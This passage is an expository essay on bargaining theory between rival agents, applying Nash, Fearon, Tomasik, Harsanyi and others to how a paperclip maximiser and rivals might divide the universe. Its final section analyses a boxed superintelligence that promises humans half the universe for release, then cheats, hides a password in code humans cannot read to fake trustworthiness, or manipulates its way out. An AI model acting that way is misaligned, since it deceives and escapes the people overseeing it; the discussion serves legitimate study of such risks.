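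The agents in Rubinstein's model can only talk. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects his procedure to Nash's solution. It considers two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that talks will break down. In both cases, as the pressure to settle becomes very slight, the result of taking turns making offers approaches the Nash solution, provided the disagreement point is chosen correctly. If talks might collapse into war, the correct disagreement point is the value of war, and A gets 59 as before.

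War might instead happen only if one side chooses it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue in *An outside option experiment* that such an alternative affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it. In their experiment, this prediction did well compared with the usual practice of treating the alternative as the disagreement point. Equally patient agents would agree on half each if neither could fight. A can get 54 by fighting, so B has to raise its offer to 54 but has no reason to offer more.

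This makes an even split hold over a wider range of odds than the Nash solution suggests. If A had a 55% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 49.5 to it, less than the 50 it would get from an even split. Its threat to fight would not be credible, so it would get half despite being stronger. In the example, the split stays even as long as neither side's chance of winning is above about 56%.

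A could do much better if it could seize part of the stock and leave B to accept the loss or fight, a case Fearon also analyses. If A knows what B would accept, it takes as much as it can without making B fight. The table shows A's share under each arrangement when both agents are linear and, where they bargain over time, equally patient.

| How the agents settle | A's share if it would win 60% of the time | A's share at even odds |
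|---|---|---|
| A seizes what it likes, and B gives in or fights | 64 | 55 |
| They take turns, and talks may collapse into war | 59 | 50 |
| They take turns, and either may choose war | 54 | 50 |
| B seizes what it likes, and A gives in or fights | 54 | 45 |

Even at equal strength, then, an agent that can act first and present its rival with the result gets more than half.

The prediction is less definite if the agents can help or harm each other between offers. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that there can then be many equilibria instead of one. The same can happen with more than two rivals. Ray describes strategies for three or more players in which anyone who deviates ends up with nothing. If the players are patient enough, this punishment can sustain many different divisions, including wasteful ones. With three players, a discount factor above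 0.5 is enough.

### Attitudes to risk

Suppose B's utility is the square root of its share while A's is still linear, and both get zero utility if talks fail. The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), where x is A's share, so A gets 2/3. Compared with an even split, this raises A's utility by 33% and lowers B's by only 18%, so the product is larger. B's share shrinks by a third, but its utility falls by less because each extra unit of matter is worth less to B than the one before.

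This is an example of a general result by the economist Alvin Roth. According to *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More*, the more risk-averse of two players gets less than half of a fixed amount under Nash's solution. That player can still get no more than half if the two negotiate over the amount one portion at a time.

The possibility of war reduces A's advantage slightly. At even odds, with 10 units destroyed, the Nash solution gives the linear agent, A, about 62 and the square-root agent, B, about 38. B gets more than a third because it now has a chance of winning something if there is no deal. But B is so averse to risk that it would accept as little as 22.5 to avoid war, half of what a linear agent would demand. Fearon notes that risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals, and that if both sides are risk-averse, this range would exist even if war destroyed nothing.

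If humanity is risk-averse about its share of the universe and a paperclip maximiser isn't, humanity would usually get less than half even if the two were equally strong. Roth and Rothblum (1982), however, find in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that risk aversion need not be a disadvantage when the deals involve risk. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* derives cases where a risk-averse bargainer does better in the alternating-offers model.

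How risk aversion is defined also matters. Under expected utility theory, a single curve describes both how much an agent values extra matter and how it feels about gambles. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) instead uses Menahem Yaari's theory, in which risk aversion affects the bargain only when the outcome is random. Under this theory, disliking gambles doesn't by itself leave an agent worse off when the division of matter involves no chance.

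Convex utility can rule out a peaceful division. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Like any agent with convex utility, it prefers a 50% chance of all the matter to a guarantee of half. If a war would destroy a tenth of the matter and each side had an even chance of winning, fighting would be worth 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 to this agent, so it would need about 64% of the matter to prefer peace. A rival with linear utility would need 45%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no division is better than war for both.

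Even these two agents could avoid fighting by tossing a coin for the whole stock, which gives each the same chance of winning it as a war would, without destroying anything. Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare but that people should be cautious about the possibility.

### Compromise in proportion to power

Tomasik argues that each side's share of a compromise depends on its probability of winning if it kept fighting for everything. That probability depends roughly on its resources and its potential for growth, so a small movement that expects to grow shouldn't settle early for too little. In his example, a paperclip maximiser with twice as much power as a staple maximiser gets two thirds of the resources, and the staple maximiser gets one third. Sákovics and Joan Esteban build a theory of bargaining on a similar idea, that how open conflict would turn out determines what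 the parties agree to.

None of this requires either side to care about the other's goal. Tomasik has serious reservations about colonising space, but he is willing to let others pursue it and hopes that in return they will guard against future suffering. A paperclip maximiser could similarly give up a third of the universe, simply because it expects the remaining two thirds to contain more paperclips than it would get by fighting.

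Weighting a compromise by power conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. Tomasik accepts this and describes the principle as "might makes right", which people may dislike but can't avoid. He gives the example of a farmer who wants slavery to return. A compromise with the farmer would be more than 99% against slavery, because opponents of slavery have nearly all the power. If the balance of power were reversed, the same principle would give a compromise more than 99% in favour of slavery, so power-weighted compromise is better understood as a prediction of what bargainers will agree to than as an account of what they deserve.

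In a footnote on the paperclip and staple case, Tomasik concedes that neither side strictly gains from compromise if the goals are completely incompatible and both agents are linear, because a guaranteed two thirds is then worth exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of everything. In Fearon's argument, the deal is better because war destroys something. If fighting destroyed nothing, two linear maximisers would have no reason to prefer dividing the universe to fighting over it.

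When two sides have partly compatible goals, both can expect to get more by compromising than by fighting. Tomasik's example is a dispute between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, he calculates that a Nash bargaining solution would give them about 88% and 34% of what they want. These figures can add up to more than 100% because the goals are partly compatible, though the stronger side still gets much more.

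### Why rivals fight anyway

If deals like these were always available, fights would be rare. Tomasik points out that two equally matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid getting hurt, yet animals do fight. Perhaps estimating the odds is too hard for them, or perhaps they settle most disputes by displaying their size and people notice only the ones that end in fights. Fearon looks for explanations that would apply even to perfectly rational opponents.

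One reason rivals fight is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't. Suppose A and B each think they have a 60% chance of winning. Each then expects 54 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units can give both of them that much. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should agree about the odds, so they can disagree only if some of the information is private. They could both gain by sharing it, but each also wants a good deal, so a weak agent has a reason to claim that it is strong. Its rival knows this and ignores claims that a weak agent could make just as easily as a strong one.

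In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. It couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by announcing how good its forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe such claims, and revealing its battle plans would have made winning less likely. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

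Agents can also end up at war when they agree about the odds of winning. Suppose A knows that fighting is worth 54 to itself but doesn't know how much war would hurt B. As far as A knows, B is equally likely to insist on 36 or to settle for 24. If A demands 64, B will certainly accept. If A demands 76, B is as likely to fight as to accept, so A expects 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 54 = 65. A therefore demands 76 and accepts a 50% risk of war, even though demanding 64 would certainly have kept the peace.

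B could try to prove its resolve by doing something that a less determined agent wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its forces. But such actions often create a risk of war themselves. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Private information can be present in many disputes that end peacefully, and on this view, whether a particular dispute ends in war is a matter of chance, like the result of a coin toss.

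A second obstacle is that some goods are hard to divide. Fearon mentions the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He finds this explanation less convincing, since the parties can usually offer money, make concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that there are deals both sides prefer to war even when the good can't be divided.

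But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose A and B agree to a draw for the whole stock that gives A a 60% chance of winning. Before the draw, this is worth 60 to A, while fighting is worth 54. If A loses, it has nothing and fighting is still worth 54, so it will break the agreement unless something now prevents it from fighting. B would do the same if it lost.

The problem of keeping promises also arises with goods that are easy to divide. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A would win 70% of the time if it struck first and only 50% if B did. If any war destroys 10 of the 100 units at stake, A needs at least 63 units to give up a surprise attack, and B needs at least 45. Both sides prefer some deals to open war, but each of those deals leaves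 at least one side better off striking first.

A shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know the odds exactly and neither gains an advantage by striking first. Suppose the stock yields 1 unit of value each year forever and both agents discount each later year by a further 10%, so that owning all of it is worth 10 units today. B has an even chance of winning a war this year, but next year its chance will fall to 10% and stay there. War costs each side 1 unit. If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, fighting will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so B will have no reason to resist when A takes everything from next year on. A could give B all of this year's yield to keep the peace, but that is worth only 1, so B attacks.

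A would promise to keep giving B a fair share after next year, because that would prevent a war that would harm A too. But B can't rely on the promise, because A will have no reason to keep it once A is stronger. According to Fearon, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down in this way in several kinds of conflict, including disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights.

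In the extreme case, the paperclip maximiser eventually controls everything. Once B can no longer threaten it, it again gains nothing by giving up matter, and it will turn B's share into paperclips whatever it agreed to. Tomasik recognises that compromise is much harder to maintain if one faction controls the reachable universe unopposed. He suggests that the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone sends out probes to colonise it. The factions could take separate regions or agree on a single mixture of their goals to spread everywhere. He also thinks it may work better for every faction to be present in each galaxy, in proportion to its power, so that each can keep the others in check locally.

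## Trades and merged goals that do better than halves

The deals so far divided a stock of matter in which every tonne was equally useful. When two linear agents divide such a stock, one gains exactly what the other loses, and only the damage done by war gives them a reason to settle. But the universe contains different kinds of resources, and two goals rarely require them in the same proportions. In an example from Tomasik, paperclip makers want planets, for the iron and carbon in steel, while a rival that wants to simulate happy lives wants stars, for energy. Each can trade what it needs less for what it needs more.

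### Planets for stars

Suppose there are 100 planets and 100 stars. Agent A can make 3 units of its product from each planet and 1 from each star. Agent B can make 1 unit of its own product from each planet and 3 from each star. Both have linear utility, so each wants as many units of its own product as possible.

Suppose the universe has 100 planets and 100 stars. Agent A can make 3 units of what it values from each planet and 1 from each star, while agent B can make 1 from each planet and 3 from each star. If they halve everything, each gets 50 planets and 50 stars and makes 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 units. If A takes all the planets and B takes all the stars, each makes 300. Either agent could make 400 with the whole universe, so trading raises each agent from half of its maximum to three quarters.

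A and B can make this trade before either owns anything. Tomasik observes that linear rivals in a winner-takes-all race can bargain as if each already owned a fraction of everything equal to its chance of winning. If A would win 60% of the time and fighting destroyed nothing, fighting would be worth 240 units to A and 160 to B. The Nash bargaining solution still gives A the planets and B the stars. If a star moved from B to A, B would lose 3 units and A would gain only 1, so A gets stars only if its chance of winning is above 62.5%. At 70%, A gets all the planets and 20 stars, worth 320 units to it, and B gets the other 80 stars, worth 240.

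Distance can make a trade possible, as the difference between planets and stars can. An agent that discounts the future would give up many distant galaxies for a few nearby ones that it could use sooner, and a patient paperclip maximiser would accept that trade.

### Other gains between linear agents

Even with only one kind of matter, the agents may be good at different jobs. Suppose both need metal that has to be mined and then refined. In an hour, A can mine 4 tonnes or refine 2, and B can mine 2 or refine 4. Working alone for three hours, each finishes 4 tonnes. If A only mines and B only refines, they finish 12 tonnes, or 6 each. Specialising matters most while the agents are still building up their industries. Once both have the best technology that physics allows, they may no longer be better at different jobs. Processing matter slowly also loses little if the stock will last for billions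 of years.

Some products might serve both goals. Tomasik imagines a staple with room for a paperclip inside it. The staple maximiser wouldn't normally add the paperclip, but it could offer to do so in return for more matter. Suppose A, the paperclip maximiser, would win two thirds of the time in a fight that used up no resources, and each tonne of the special staples also contains half as many paperclips as a tonne of ordinary paperclips. If B, the staple maximiser, gets half the matter and uses the special design, A ends up with 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of its maximum, compared with 0.67 from fighting. B gets 0.5 instead of 0.33. This is also the Nash bargaining solution, so an agent with twice its rival's strength agrees to an even split of the matter, though a different staple design would give a different split. Designs this convenient are probably rare, since the best possible staple is unlikely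 to be good at holding paperclips.

The agents can also share work that both need done, such as research in physics and mathematics, and defence against disasters or hostile third parties that could destroy everything. If each would otherwise use 10 of its 50 units of matter on the same research, they can use 5 each and share the results, which leaves each with 45 units for its product instead of 40. Agents that disagree about the facts can also bet with each other, and both can expect to win.

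Two equal rivals can gain only a limited amount by trading over their separate goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers two people who each have a galaxy and different ideas of what to do with it. Even if they found a way to use both galaxies that was almost perfect by both their standards, each would get only about twice as much value as without the trade.

### Goods that everyone values a little

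Forethought argues that much larger gains are possible if many agents share a goal, even one that none of them cares about much. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can use to run simulations of themselves or to make something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. They value both linearly, but they value a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and they care almost nothing about anyone else's simulations.

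Acting alone, everyone runs simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all make the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, for a value of 1,000. In general, N equal owners gain by switching if a unit of the shared good is worth more than 1/N of a unit of their private good. With two owners, each must value the shared good more than half as much as its own product, and the most they can gain is again a factor of two.

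Each owner would do even better if the others switched and it didn't. In the example, someone who kept running simulations while everyone else made the shared good would get almost 1,001. Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. A single refusal ruins the deal if everyone has to sign, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them. Someone who expected the contract could also change their own values to stop wanting the good, so that nobody would ask them to help fund it. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to pay for such goods, although it is unsure how far its conclusions hold when people's values aren't linear. For example, people who always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods wouldn't spend more if a deal made those goods cheaper.

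A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser can't make this kind of trade, because by definition each values only its own product. If each also cared enough about some third thing, their best deal might be to fill the universe with that and make no paperclips or staples.

### The values handshake

Trading lets each agent keep its own goal and its own territory. In a blog post about cooperation across possible worlds, the writer Scott Alexander described a closer arrangement, now called a values handshake, in which two agents replace themselves with one successor that serves both goals. According to Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, he published the post on April Fools' Day, which gave him plausible deniability.

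In Alexander's story, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. If the two fought, either could be destroyed. The winner would have spent resources on weapons and might be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might do something desperate, such as destroying the universe. Since both are superintelligent, they may also be able to predict the result, which would make fighting pointless. They could sign a treaty that gave each half the universe. But if both know the paperclip AI would win 60% of the time, Alexander suggests they could instead rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

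The successor could use each resource for whichever product it suited best, without haggling, and would deal with outsiders as a single agent. A merger might also prevent the cheating that ended so many of the earlier deals, because once both agents have become the successor, neither is left to break the agreement. They would still have to trust each other while rewriting themselves. Each would also need to identify its own goal precisely enough to copy it into the successor, which could be difficult for an AI whose goal is spread through a neural network.

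### What Harsanyi's theorem requires of the successor

A sensible successor wouldn't choose a plan if another plan was better for one parent and no worse for the other. A plan that can't be improved in this way is Pareto-optimal. Halving the planets and stars isn't Pareto-optimal, because both agents prefer to specialise. Neither is a literal 60–40 mix, in which 60 planets and 60 stars go to paperclips and the rest to thumbtacks. With the outputs used earlier, that mix gives A 240 units and B 160, when each could have 300.

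The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about what such a successor must be like. He presented it in an article in 1955 and developed it in a book in 1977, as d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, recount. The theorem assumes that both parents and the successor meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that each maximises expected utility. It also assumes a principle that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. The successor's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parents' utility functions, apart from an added constant that makes no difference to its choices:

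U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a version for plans of action, which they call policies. If the parents have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. (If one weight is zero, the successor also has to break ties in favour of the neglected parent.)

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The successor can commit to one of two policies by lottery before it does anything else. By varying the odds, it can reach every point on the straight line between them, so the available points form a shape with no dents in its edge. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along the upper right edge. At any point there, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting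 into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

People who dislike adding up utilities may hope to find a better rule. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which discusses an AI that would act on everyone's preferences, warns that any alternative can lead the AI to make a choice that is bad for every single person. For example, suppose the successor maximises the expected value of

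0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b

where a and b are the amounts of the two products. With uniform matter this produces exactly the 60–40 mix that Alexander describes. Now suppose a risky new process has an even chance of tripling the output of both products and of destroying nine tenths of it. On average, output would rise by 55%, so both linear parents would want to try it. The successor would refuse, because the logarithms make it afraid of a loss that neither parent minds nearly as much.

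Harsanyi offered the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Mongin (1994) reports in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Amartya Sen and others rejected this use of it. Sen thought the theorem had little ethical import because it describes how to represent certain preferences with numbers. Utilities inferred from choices between lotteries may not measure how well off anyone is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that if a utilitarian ranking of outcomes by summed utility already exists, an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank them by a weighted version of that sum. Two maximisers planning a merger don't have to settle this dispute, because they need the theorem only to avoid waste. It leaves them free to choose any weights they can agree on.

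### Weights are not shares

A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would not produce Alexander's 60–40 mix. With planets and stars, if w is the weight on A's goal, the successor compares 3w with 1 − w for each planet, and w with 3(1 − w) for each star. It gives planets to A if w is above 0.25, and stars to A only if w is above 0.75. Any weight between those two figures therefore gives A all the planets and the rival goal all the stars. With uniform matter, everything goes to A if w is above 0.5 and to the rival goal if w is below it.

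| Weight on A's goal | Planets and stars | Uniform matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Everything to B | Everything to B |
| 0.40 | Planets to A, stars to B | Everything to B |
| 0.50 | Planets to A, stars to B | Any split |
| 0.60 | Planets to A, stars to B | Everything to A |
| 0.80 | Everything to A | Everything to A |

If the two AIs in Alexander's story were dividing uniform matter and gave their successor weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor would make only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would then rather fight than merge, because fighting gave it a 40% chance of winning everything. The theorem allows a 60–40 division of uniform matter only if the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. With those weights the successor is indifferent among all possible splits, so its goal gives it no reason to choose 60–40.

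The contract therefore has to specify more than the weights. For uniform matter, it could set a quota of 60% for paperclips, or the agents could draw lots before the merger, with a 60% chance of a successor that wants only paperclips. Linear agents value the quota and the lottery equally. But a lottery would be wasteful for the planets and stars, since it is worth only 240 and 160 to the agents. A fixed quota of each resource would waste just as much unless the contract also allowed swaps.

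The weights also affect how the successor responds to unexpected discoveries. A weight of either 0.5 or 0.6 on A's goal leads to the same division of planets and stars today. But suppose the successor discovers how to make 2.1 units of A's product from each star instead of 1. With equal weights, B keeps the stars, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 2.1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A's use of a star scores 1.26 and B's scores 1.2, so every star goes to A and B's output falls from 300 to 0. B might accept this risk in return for something else, but it would need to consider the risk before signing.

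The safest approach is to bargain over whole policies, including what the successor will do after each possible discovery. The agents could, for example, choose the policy that maximises the product of their expected gains over fighting, as in Nash's solution. Because this product uses the gains expected at the outset, it doesn't make the successor avoid risks that both agents would take. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that the chosen policy maximises some weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, and the contract can then specify how to break ties.

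### When the parents disagree about the facts

So far both parents have had the same beliefs. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can be wasteful when the parents' beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Nobody has seen the cake yet. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

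If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry it out. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if the weight on Alice is below 1/3, cuts the cake in half if the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if the weight is higher.

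Critch and Russell find that a Pareto-optimal robot must judge how good an action is for each person using that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that their beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed. If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake. The arithmetic is the same as for updating a probability on evidence, except that here the evidence changes how much each person's wishes count. If both people always give the same probability to what the robot sees, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

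With linear agents and uniform matter, the effect can be drastic. Suppose the successor starts with a weight of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on staples, then observes an event that the paperclip parent had given a probability of 0.3 and the staple parent 0.6. The weights become 0.18 and 0.24, or about 0.43 and 0.57 after rescaling, and all the matter goes to staples. Both parents may have willingly agreed to this, because each thought it would probably win.

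Such bets could even help agents whose disagreement would otherwise lead to war. In the earlier example, A and B each expected 54 of the 100 units from fighting, because both thought they had a 60% chance of winning. If they could simulate the war reliably and give all the matter to whichever side won the simulation, each would expect 60 and prefer this to a real war.

Critch and Russell assume that the parents know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and call this assumption critical. Two rational agents that had shared all their information might have nothing left to bet on. A bet also creates a loser, who may want to leave the agreement once the result is known. Critch and Russell mention this problem for contracts between people who remain separate, and a full merger would avoid it.

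Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations deciding whether to share one very powerful AI system. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may build its own and cut corners on safety to finish first. He argues that asking whose values a shared system should serve is pointless unless sharing is attractive enough for the system to be built. A contract that lets each side bet on its own predictions is one way to make sharing more attractive.

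### Putting two goals on one scale

Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, the same weights can lead to opposite results. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples, and the staple agent starts counting half-staples, which doubles all its utilities. With uniform matter, a tonne then scores 0.6 as paperclips and 0.8 as staples, so the successor switches from making only paperclips to only staples. The contract therefore needs a rule for normalising the two utility functions.

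One simple rule for merging goals scales each agent's utility so that its worst possible result is 0 and its best is 1. In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong reports that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had looked for a single correct way to merge goals. This rule had more good properties than the others they considered, but he calls it very silly because it ignores power. He imagines a meeting between a republic that spans the galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. Under this rule, the slug's wishes would count about as heavily as the republic's, so a large part of the galaxy's industry would serve the slug.

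Armstrong's alternative scores outcomes for each agent on a scale where 0 is what it would have without a deal and 1 is what it would have if it also controlled all of the other agent's decisions. The agents then maximise the sum of their scores. The difference between 0 and 1 is a single leaf for the republic and a galaxy for the slug. Each leaf therefore adds a lot to the republic's score and almost nothing to the slug's, so the republic gets nearly everything it wants.

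For two linear agents with uniform matter, Armstrong's normalisation gives the agents weights proportional to their shares of the resources. If A holds 60 units and B holds 40, A's scale covers the 40 units it lacks and B's covers the 60 it lacks. Each unit is therefore worth 1/40 to A and 1/60 to B, so the weights are in the ratio 60 to 40. The successor then gives everything to A because A has the larger weight.

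Wei Dai raised this objection in the comments on Armstrong's proposal. If Alice and Carol are both linear, whoever owns slightly more gets everything. Another commenter pointed out that this could make Alice turn down a gift. Suppose she has 51 units and Carol has 49, and someone offers Alice 10 more units and Carol 14. Both would be richer, but Carol would be ahead by 63 to 61 and would get everything, so Alice refuses.

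Dai also showed that an agent can gain under the rule by being easily satisfied. Suppose Alice and Bob own one unit each, and Alice's utility is linear. Bob values his first unit fully, the next 0.9 of a unit at a ninth of that rate, and anything beyond that not at all. Control of Alice's unit would add 0.1 to Bob's utility, so the rule multiplies his utilities by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units. Under Nash's solution, by contrast, diminishing returns tended to reduce an agent's share.

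Armstrong accepted that the rule works as Dai described. He replied that anyone who maximises a sum along a straight line will almost always end up at one end of it, and that an agent has no further reason to prefer the middle because its utility function should already include its dislike of risk. He also thought that more complicated preferences would leave few long straight lines. An agent that had no idea whom it would meet could expect to gain from the rule as often as it lost, but this defence works only while the agents are ignorant. Before two linear agents know which of them holds more, each values a rule that gives everything to the richer one as much as an even split. Once they know that the holdings are 51 and 49, the poorer one knows that it would lose all 49 of its units under the rule.

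Another approach is to compare the goals by what each agent would pay. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob share a pile of tokens that Alice can exchange for pennies and Bob for millions of dollars. If we rescale both utilities to run from 0 to 1, this difference disappears and an equal division of the tokens looks efficient. But both do better if Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice. The post suggests that they split the money equally, though one commenter objected that this gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. The approach also needs something that both sides value and can hand over. Two maximisers dividing the whole universe have no outside money, but one can give the other stars in exchange for planets.

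Dai suggested looking at methods such as Nash's, which don't maximise a sum directly. To guarantee that neither loses from the merger, the agents generally have to pick a deal that is better for both and then work backwards to the weights. Nash's solution also doesn't need a common scale. If matter is uniform and the agents gain nothing by avoiding a war, it leaves them with the 51 and 49 units they started with.

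## Bargains between agents that cannot enforce them or never meet

A merger holds because it leaves no separate agents who could break the agreement. Agents that stay separate need some other reason to keep their word, which is hard to find once one of them has all the power. Suppose humans have built a paperclip maximiser and locked it in a box. If they keep it there, they expect somebody else's AI to take everything soon. The maximiser promises that if they open the box, it will make paperclips from half of the universe and use the other half for whatever humans value. Both sides would rather have half than nothing, but once the maximiser is out, no one can make it keep its promise.

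By then the humans have already opened the box, and nothing the agent does can change that. If it considers only what its actions will cause, it is in the same position as the agent that nobody could stop, and it keeps everything.

### When the promise is worth keeping

Some decision theorists think an agent can have a reason to keep a bargain that no one can enforce. They often begin with Newcomb's problem, in which a very good predictor offers an agent two boxes. Box B holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in box A if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Whatever the boxes already contain, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only box A, yet agents that take both usually find box A empty.

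Under logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Such an agent takes only box A, because its choice also determines what the predictor predicted. For the same reason, it would keep its promise to the humans if they could predict whether it would do so and opened the box only if it would. It would get half a universe of paperclips by keeping the promise and none by breaking it.

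Nate Soares argued in 2022 that this offers humans very little, because people are wrong to treat logical decision theory as a disposition to be friendly. He imagines a predictor that puts a million dollars in box A whatever it expects the agent to do. The agent that took one box in Newcomb's problem now takes both, because it leaves the second box only when the predictor's action depends on its choice.

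Suppose the person with the key studies the agent's code, doesn't fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will keep its promise at 50%. Opening the box seems worth a quarter of the universe in expectation, which is better than she expects from the next AI, so she opens it. But she would have made the same guess about an agent that was going to cheat, so the agent gets out whether or not it plans to keep its promise. Cheating gets it twice as many paperclips, so it cheats and she gets nothing.

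We can work out how well she would need to tell them apart. Let h be the chance that she releases an agent that would pay, and c the chance that she releases one that would cheat. If she asks for a share f of the universe, paying is worth (1 − f)h to the agent and cheating is worth c, so it pays only if

(1 − f)h > c

To get half, she must be more than twice as likely to release an honest agent as a cheat, but to get 1% she needs to be only about 1% more likely. In Newcomb's problem, where the agent gives up $1,000 for the sake of a million, the predictor needs to be right only just over 50.05% of the time.

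Smaller requests are therefore easier to justify, and Soares considers a request for a single star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. He still expects the agent to refuse, because a superintelligence could use a star's worth of resources to study the person who released it and become almost certain that she had been looking in the wrong place. Ruling out a 10⁻²⁴ chance takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide.

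The agent has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but a stronger reason to make it only seem so. In one of Soares's examples, it hides a password in a part of its code that humans can't interpret. It keeps its promises to anyone who can find the password, such as a more advanced alien civilisation, and cheats everyone else. Soares also expects that a real superintelligence would simply manipulate its way out of the box.

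If humans could verify the promise, they wouldn't have to settle for half. Soares suggests that they could leave the agent switched off unless it designed a successor that would verifiably use 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and the rest for what humans want. If it refused, they could store it and try another AI. This assumes that some AI would accept a thousandth. If all the candidates reasoned alike and held out for more, the humans would have to bargain. The plan also requires humans to describe what they want precisely enough for the successor to provide it, and Soares thinks that anyone who could do all this could build an AI that helped them without a deal. The agent's share therefore ranges from everything, if humans can't verify its promise, to perhaps a thousandth, if they can, and keeping the agent in a box gives no reason to expect an even split.

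### Pledging half before anyone has won

An agent might have a reason to share even with a rival that has already lost. Suppose a paperclip agent and a staple agent each have an even chance of ending up with the whole universe. Before either knows who will win, each pledges to give its rival half the universe if it wins.

The pledges replace a gamble on everything with a guaranteed half. At even odds, a linear agent gains nothing from this, because it values both at 0.5. A square-root agent's expected utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, so two such agents would both want to make the pledge. Even a square-root agent with a 70% chance of winning would do slightly better by promising half, whereas a linear agent with any advantage would do worse.

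Both sides can gain from a deal even if only one is averse to risk, but the split is usually uneven. If humanity has square-root utility and its rival is a linear paperclip maximiser, the Nash bargaining solution gives humanity about 37% of the universe and paperclips about 63%, whichever side wins. Humanity accepts a smaller expected share in return for a guaranteed one, which raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.61. The maximiser expects 26% more paperclips than it would without the deal.

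Two pure maximisers need some further reason to make the pledge, such as a difference between the possible worlds that makes one of them better suited to one product. This resembles the planets and stars example, except that only one of the two worlds will ever exist. Suppose the agents are equally likely to win. In the world where the paperclip agent wins, a tonne of matter makes either 1 paperclip or 3 staples, and in the world where the staple agent wins, it makes either 3 paperclips or 1 staple. Without a pledge, each agent expects 0.5 units of its product per tonne. Pledging half raises this to 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and pledging everything raises it to 1.5. If each world suited its winner's product instead, any pledge would leave both agents worse off.

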